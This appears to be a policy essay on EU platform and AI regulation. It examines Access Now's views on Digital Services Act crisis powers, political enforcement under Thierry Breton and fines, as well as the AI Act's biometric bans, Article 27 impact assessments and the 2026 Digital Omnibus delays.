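The Commission lost the power to act alone and indefinitely, but the definition of a crisis remains broad. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* notes that the law's recitals mention even "emerging conflicts", and that the Board can recommend action by simple majority. Platforms choose their own measures, but the Commission monitors them and can order a review, so its preferences will influence those choices. A platform could challenge the decision in the EU courts, though the measures might expire before a judgment. Access Now still found the mechanism "incredibly alarming" after the deal.

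### Thierry Breton and the politics of enforcement

Once the law was in place, Pírková argued that evidence, rather than political sentiment, should guide its enforcement. In an evidence-led case, the Commission identifies a duty, investigates how the platform's systems work and publishes preliminary findings. The company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. Enforcement becomes political when an official who hasn't shown that the company breached a duty threatens a penalty to influence what people may say or see. Pírková and her allies accused Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, of doing this several times.

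In July 2023, during riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron raised the possibility of blocking social media. Breton then suggested that the DSA could allow authorities to block platforms that failed to remove hateful content. Access Now and 65 other organisations demanded clarification, and Pírková said that the law "is not a tool for censorship" (Access Now's *DSA Is Not A Censorship Tool*).

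The law permits blocking only under strict conditions. A national regulator must first exhaust its other powers and demand an action plan from the company. The infringement must continue, cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A court then decides whether to order a temporary block, normally for four weeks. Failure to remove hateful posts during a riot would not by itself meet these conditions. The duties of very large platforms also did not apply until late August 2023.

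According to Access Now, Breton later clarified that shutdowns were unlawful under the DSA "except under extreme circumstances". Access Now's headline, "no internet shutdowns under DSA", was therefore too absolute. The organisation's own position is stricter than the law because it opposes blocking platforms even in emergencies.

After Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, Breton wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, and gave X 24 hours to respond. Access Now called for a precise reading of the DSA and for due process. The Commission also recommended a system for member states to coordinate their response until the DSA applied in full. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Pírková replied that responses to illegal content must be proportionate even in wartime, and that anti-terrorist measures often carry racist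 bias and silence critics of human rights abuses.

The Commission had better legal grounds here than in the blocking dispute. The spread of illegal content is a systemic risk under Article 34, and a war can plausibly increase it, so the Commission was entitled to ask platforms what they were doing. But it has a formal procedure for requesting information, and the DSA sets no 24-hour deadline for removing posts. Breton's public letters grouped illegal content with disinformation, which is often lawful. The DSA can address lawful disinformation through a platform's systems, such as recommendations that amplify it, but does not require the platform to delete it. In January 2024, Access Now and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed Breton's assurance that enforcement would fully respect fundamental rights.

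Breton sent X another letter on 12 August 2024, hours before its owner, Elon Musk, interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. He cited the interview and far-right riots in the UK, and warned that the Commission could use speech inciting "violence, hate and racism" in its open case against X. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and EFF protested. Pírková said the DSA should never be "a political tool to impose disproportionate content restrictions" (ARTICLE 19's *EU: Political posturing vs. human rights*).

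The three organisations objected that Breton had not explained how events in the UK created a systemic risk inside the EU, or why an interview with a presidential candidate required mitigation. They also asked how a platform could prevent harm from a future conversation without general monitoring. Article 34 covers elections and how people use a service, so X's handling of a large live event could be relevant to an investigation. But Breton identified no fault in X's systems, and he was warning about what two people might say. This was the clearest case of political enforcement. The Commission distanced its president from the letter, and Breton resigned the next month.

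### Censorship and weak enforcement

In December 2025, the US State Department restricted visas for Breton and several civil society leaders who had campaigned against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of belonging to a "global censorship-industrial complex" and said European ideologues had coerced American platforms into punishing American viewpoints. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, flatly rejected the charge in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026). In July 2026, a US court ruled against the broader visa policy (Techdirt, *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, 2026), but the ruling did not settle how the DSA affects speech.

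The DSA's vague risk categories and very large fines give companies a reason to remove lawful posts when a commissioner complains, whether or not Rubio's claim of a conspiracy is true. Some of the DSA's supporters share this concern about censorship. EFF's Christoph Schmon said Breton's 2024 letter raised fears of "a global censorship tool". The DSA Human Rights Alliance's *Principles for a Human Rights-Centered Application of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which Access Now supports, warns that ambiguous provisions could allow politicised enforcement.

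The fines give little support to the claim that the Commission punishes viewpoints. The first three were:

| Company | Fine | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| X (December 2025) | €120 million | Blue checkmarks that deceived users and could expose them to scams |
| Temu (first half of 2026) | €200 million | A risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping |
| AliExpress (July 2026) | €550 million | Poor assessment and control of illegal goods, some of which its systems recommended to shoppers |

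None of these findings depended on a political opinion, and two of the three companies are Chinese. The AliExpress case is close to the design Pírková supported. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company judged its moderation by a single flattering measure, while its own tests showed dangerous goods staying online for weeks. But a list of fines cannot show whether a platform quietly removed posts after an official's letter, so it does not disprove the more careful version of the censorship argument.

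The most contested case, X's request that the EU's General Court annul its fine, is still undecided. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission responded that it had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In November 2025 the General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform, holding that the risks such platforms pose justify the extra duties.

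Other critics think the Commission does too little. It opened its case against Meta in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026. It found that millions of these advertisements had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If those findings hold, Meta completed its assessments each year without fixing a problem it had already identified.

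Basic user rights have also been slow to arrive. The Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make reporting and complaints easily accessible on Facebook and Instagram only on 30 November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Pírková had considered these procedures among the most important for people whose posts a platform wrongly removes.

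Enforcement accelerated in 2026. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) describes new proceedings against Snapchat and preliminary findings against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The charge of weak enforcement is therefore less convincing than a year earlier, but the delays remain serious. Most of the recent cases concern consumer protection, child safety and addictive design, so they provide little evidence of how the Commission would handle a dispute over political speech.

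### The rule-of-law checklist

Other countries have looked to the DSA as a model. In the checklist *Platform Accountability*, Pírková, Sampieri and Zaghdoudi (2024) argue that before adopting such a law, a state should have the institutions to prevent its abuse. Their five preconditions are checks on state power, an independent judiciary, transparent government, a free civic space and properly enforced data protection. Access Now released the checklist, dated December 2024, on 13 January 2025.

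The reasoning is that a platform law gives someone the power to decide what counts as a risk and whether a company has done enough to address it. If the government controls the regulator, it can use that power against critical media or exclude hostile civil society groups. If it also controls the courts, nobody can reverse the regulator's decisions. The checklist therefore calls for regulators with their own legal mandate and reliable funding, whose heads serve fixed terms and whose decisions only independent courts can overturn. Governments should enforce data protection before they regulate platforms, partly because information about people's communications can reveal sensitive traits.

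The checklist argues mainly from legal principles and court rulings, and does not compare countries that copied the DSA with countries that did not. Its central claim is still persuasive, because a duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" would mean something very different under a regulator that answers to the ruling party. But the checklist neither ranks its conditions nor sets a threshold for how much a state must achieve first, and few countries would meet them all. It cites a Court of Justice case against Poland over the independence of its judges, which shows that even an EU member can fall short. Waiting would also keep people in countries with weak institutions dependent on the platforms' own rules. As a partial answer, the checklist suggests that some states could strengthen existing bodies, such as data protection and electoral authorities, before creating a new regulator.

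The EU does not fully meet the standard either. Under the checklist, platform regulators should be free of government control, but the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is the EU's executive. National governments also nominate its members. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in independent courts, but an informal letter like Breton's is much harder to challenge because it contains no binding decision for a court to annul.

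## The AI Act: biometric bans and fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses in areas such as policing, recruitment and welfare, and leaves most other systems alone. Pírková is not known to have published an assessment of the final law. Caterina Rodelli, an EU policy analyst, was among the colleagues who spoke for Access Now instead. In Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground*, Rodelli called for transparency whenever border technology moves from research projects into use. Pírková's closest contribution, a 2023 paper on impact assessments for platforms, borrows from the draft AI Act.

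### Four biometric technologies

Remote biometric identification identifies people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. Live identification does this while people walk past a camera, so police can stop someone within minutes. Retrospective identification runs the same comparison on recordings and can show who attended a protest weeks earlier. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not remote identification, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

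Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, for example by age or presumed ethnicity, without necessarily identifying them. Emotion recognition infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice.

### The case for a ban

Access Now set out its demands in Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the AI Act* (2021), four months after the Commission proposed the law. It argued that safeguards cannot reduce some risks enough, so the law has to prohibit certain uses. The case that it and its allies made against identification in public rests on three premises:

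1. People who know that cameras can identify them are less willing to protest, meet or speak openly.
2. Safeguards cannot remove this effect, because the system must scan every passer-by to find one wanted person.
3. Where safeguards cannot protect a fundamental right, the law should ban the practice.

The first premise is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the people who stayed at home. The second resembles Pírková and Pallero's argument that a filter must examine every upload to find the forbidden one. False alarms are a further problem, as with upload filters. If 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are wanted, a system that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand would give police about 109 alerts, about 100 of them wrong.

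But the second premise is too absolute. A short, judge-authorised scan that deletes the data of everyone who does not match intrudes less than permanent surveillance. The disagreement is about whether people would trust those limits enough to behave as they did before.

Access Now objects to emotion recognition whether or not the technology works. People suffer the consequences of its errors, for example when police detain someone whom software has wrongly labelled aggressive. Even accurate readings would intrude on freedom of thought, a right that permits no interference. Access Now also cited a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that the science did not support reading emotions from faces, and a study in which such systems assigned more negative emotions to Black people. The evidence on accuracy is now seven years old, and better models could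 weaken it. The objection about freedom of thought would remain, though it is less convincing for a medical device that a patient has chosen to use.

On biometric categorisation, Access Now distinguished physical traits, such as hair colour, from traits that the body does not determine, such as political views. It used the line "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face" to sum up the objection to inferring people's politics from their faces.

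It also found a loophole in the draft's definition of biometric data, which covered only data that could identify a unique person, so software that reads heart rate or gait might not have been covered by the rules. The final definition drops that condition.

### The police case and the final bans

Governments wanted to keep live identification for urgent searches. A 2021 Council of the EU document describes three of the Commission's proposed bans as absolute and lists live police identification separately. The best example for an exception is an abducted child whom police believe to be in a railway station. Officers cannot study every face, an hour's delay may be fatal, and a search for one child is much narrower than a search for anyone with a criminal record. Opponents reply that police can run such a search only if the cameras and software are already in place, and that governments will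 then find other uses for them.

Access Now pushed for a stricter text throughout the negotiations. In April 2022 it welcomed a proposed ban on predicting whether an individual will offend, but regretted that Parliament's draft did not ban emotion recognition or predictions about places and groups (Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*). In February 2023 it helped launch a coalition seeking to ban AI lie detectors and systems that predict migration in order to prevent it (Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*). In June 2023 Parliament adopted much of the set of biometric bans campaigners wanted, but the final negotiations narrowed those bans.

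| Subject | Access Now, August 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote identification in public | A wider ban than the Commission's, which covered only live police use and had exceptions | A full ban on live use. Police could search recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission | A ban on live police use, with exceptions. Retrospective use is high-risk but legal |
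| Emotion recognition | A complete ban | A ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | A ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban in public spaces, and everywhere for traits such as political orientation | A ban on sorting people by sensitive traits | A ban on inferring traits such as race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police uses |
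| Impact assessments | Required for all high-risk AI | Required for nearly all high-risk AI, with consultation | Required mainly for public bodies |

Under the final Article 5, police may use live identification in three situations: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that permits this. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data. They must also complete an impact assessment.

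These conditions follow the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality more closely than the one-hour removal orders do, because approval normally comes before the interference. The rules for retrospective searches are weaker. Police looking for a known suspect can wait up to 48 hours to seek approval, and they don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from evidence linked to the crime. An administrative body can give the approval, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

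The largest gaps concern migration and national security. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. It classifies AI lie detectors at borders as high-risk instead of banning them. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Access Now had signed a statement published by EDRi (2023) that called for public transparency in these fields. Access Now repeated the demand the following month in *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, an open letter to Parliament's negotiators.

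Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, thought that accepting AI bans in law could set a global precedent. The Pirate Party's members of Parliament refused to support the law because negotiators had abandoned the comprehensive ban (Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*). A coalition statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2024) criticised "many missed opportunities". EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warned that the exceptions could legitimise live face recognition.

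Both views have some support. The final Act contains more bans than the Commission proposed, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits groups including Access Now with an important role in protecting rights. But the exceptions to these bans also give governments a template for national laws. Trojánek writes in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* that the interior ministry restricted a biometric surveillance bill to airports only after civil society objected. The ministry's explanatory memorandum left open the possibility of extending it to other public places.

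The workplace ban also has an exception, and in January 2025 Access Now and other groups warned that companies would use it by marketing emotion recognition as a health and safety tool (Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*). An employer could claim that software measuring stress prevents accidents and then use the results to judge performance.

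### Pírková's model for impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a documented examination of how a system may harm people's rights and what its operator will do about it. Pírková drafted Access Now's *Towards Meaningful Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the DSA* (2023) with Marlena Wisniak and Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They wanted to prevent the DSA's yearly risk assessments from becoming a "tick box" exercise. Their method has six parts:

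1. The platform describes its service and how its systems interact, including what each algorithm optimises for and what it assumes about people.
2. It explains its method, including how it measures harm and weighs competing interests.
3. It lists every actual or foreseeable negative effect on the rights in the EU Charter.
4. It selects the most significant effects and justifies the choice.
5. It examines these in depth, asking whether a less harmful means would achieve the same aim.
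6. It decides what to change, and abandons any practice that is incompatible with the Charter and that it cannot fix.

The first part takes its list of technical details from the draft AI Act. A platform would also have to identify which feature of which system causes the removal of lawful posts, not merely state that moderation may remove them.

An effect's significance depends on its severity and probability. Severity depends on how seriously the effect interferes with a right, how many people it affects, whether it is irreversible and whether a remedy could restore those people to their earlier position. People without an account count too, since incitement on a platform can endanger them. The authors would also prioritize emergencies, effects on vulnerable groups and automated systems that restrict speech before publication.

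They give no formula for combining these factors. Irreversible harm to a few people could rank above or below minor harm to millions, and the company makes the first judgement. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Malgieri and Santos (2025) point out in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that "risk", "impact" and "harm" to fundamental rights are terms for similar things.

Consultation is meant to correct the company's bias. Platforms would consult at least once a year, starting with the people their systems affect most, and would explain how the answers changed the assessment. The authors suggest paying participants for their time and translating the material. Civil society groups would see the full assessment before the audit, in confidence if necessary. Companies could not use trade secrecy to hide key information about harm.

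The first three years of DSA assessments suggest that these demands were reasonable and that companies have not met them. ECNL reviewed assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from 2023 to 2025 and found some progress but major gaps (EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*). ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* asks for information to support the platforms' claims, and for an account of whom they consulted and what changed as a result. ECNL was partly judging the platforms against recommendations it had helped write, so its review is better evidence of missing information than of harm to users.

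### What Article 27 requires

The AI Act uses the same term for a more limited exercise. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that the duty falls only on certain deployers (people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority): public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts job applications with high-risk software does not have this duty.

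| Question | The 2023 paper | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the assessment cover? | The whole service and every Charter right | How and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, human oversight, and plans for when harm occurs |
| Whom must the assessor consult? | Affected communities, civil society and experts | Nobody |
| What if the harm cannot be reduced? | Abandon the practice if it is incompatible with the Charter | Article 27 contains no duty to stop |
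| Who receives the results? | The Commission, auditors and civil society | The national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems |
| What does the public see? | A detailed report, including the method and the measures taken | A summary in an EU database if the deployer is a public authority, except in policing and migration |

The Act mentions consultation only in Recital 96, part of its explanatory preamble, as something deployers could do. Parliament's 2023 version would have required deployers to notify affected groups and to refrain from using a system if they had no plan to reduce the harm.

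The lighter duty makes practical sense because a small town, unlike a very large platform, may have no compliance staff and no control over the technology it uses. But a welfare office can do more damage to one person's life than a platform can, and the Act applies the same lighter duty to a small town and a national tax authority.

### A city that looks for welfare fraud

Suppose a city buys software that gives each of its 20,000 benefit recipients a fraud score, and inspectors investigate the 1,000 with the highest scores. The software was trained on past investigations, which concentrated on immigrant neighbourhoods, so it gives people there higher scores whether or not they commit more fraud.

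Under Pírková, Wisniak and Iwańska's method, the city would ask what the score optimises for and how often it is wrong for each group, and would list its effects on equality, privacy and social assistance. A suspended payment would count as severe if it led to an eviction, because repaying the money later would not restore the home. Recipients could point out before the launch that the software treats irregular hours as suspicious. If the city could not correct a discriminatory score, it would have to drop the system.

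Under the AI Act, the city could avoid an assessment if its software is not classified as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier might argue that its software only selects files for a person to check. That argument should fail if a high score regularly leads to the loss of benefits, but the supplier and the city are the first to decide whether the software is high-risk.

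If the city accepts that the system is high-risk, it must describe the risks using information from the supplier. It may also rely on an assessment the supplier has already made. Neither helps much if the supplier never measured errors by ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let deployers process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but they do not require the city to look for it.

The city then sends its results to the market surveillance authority. It does not need the authority's approval, and unlike under the DSA, no independent auditor checks the assessment. Article 27 is also not on the Act's list of provisions whose violation can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Penalties depend on national law, and each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

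A woman whom the software wrongly flags could read in a public summary that trained staff review every score, but she would not learn that inspectors rarely overrule the software. The Act will give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The city could argue that opening an investigation is not such a decision. She would then have to wait until she lost her benefits and challenge that decision in court, where a detailed assessment would have been useful evidence.

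### What applies in December 2026

None of the Article 27 duties applies to the city yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in late July, days before most high-risk rules were due to apply. The timetable is now:

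| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, including the biometric ones |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, with an exception for police |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
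| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for areas such as welfare, policing and recruitment, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The ninth ban covers tools intended for this purpose, as well as tools that can readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. In 2021, Access Now pointed out that labelling a pornographic deepfake does not undo the harm to the woman it depicts. It also asked for a mechanism to add new bans as evidence emerged. Legislators later accepted that this practice needed a ban, but had to amend the Act to add it.

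The legislators' main reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards showing them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of them only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many countries had also been late in appointing authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

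The lack of finished technical standards is a good reason to postpone requirements on accuracy or technical documentation, because a company could build a system and then find that it doesn't meet the standard. But it hardly justifies postponing the impact assessments in Article 27, since a city can record whom its software will affect and how they can complain without an engineering standard. The legislators could have kept the original date for that duty, but they postponed nearly all the high-risk rules together. They also postponed the rule on approval for retrospective police searches, so until December 2027 only other laws, such as data protection law, restrict those searches.

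Critics who think the Act is too strict were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they delay excessive demands on high-risk systems instead of removing them. The delay also leaves people subject to these systems without protections that the EU had already agreed for at least another 16 months.

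The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A city that installs fraud software now could therefore use it for more than three years without an Article 27 assessment.

The amendments also changed how equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents under the Act. The original text let them ask the city directly. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which requests the documents from the city if necessary and must respond without undue delay. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

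The omnibus also gives Pírková's 2023 paper a new use. When a very large platform contains an AI system, regulators will review the platform's DSA risk assessment before they examine the system under the AI Act. A vague assessment would therefore weaken supervision under both laws.
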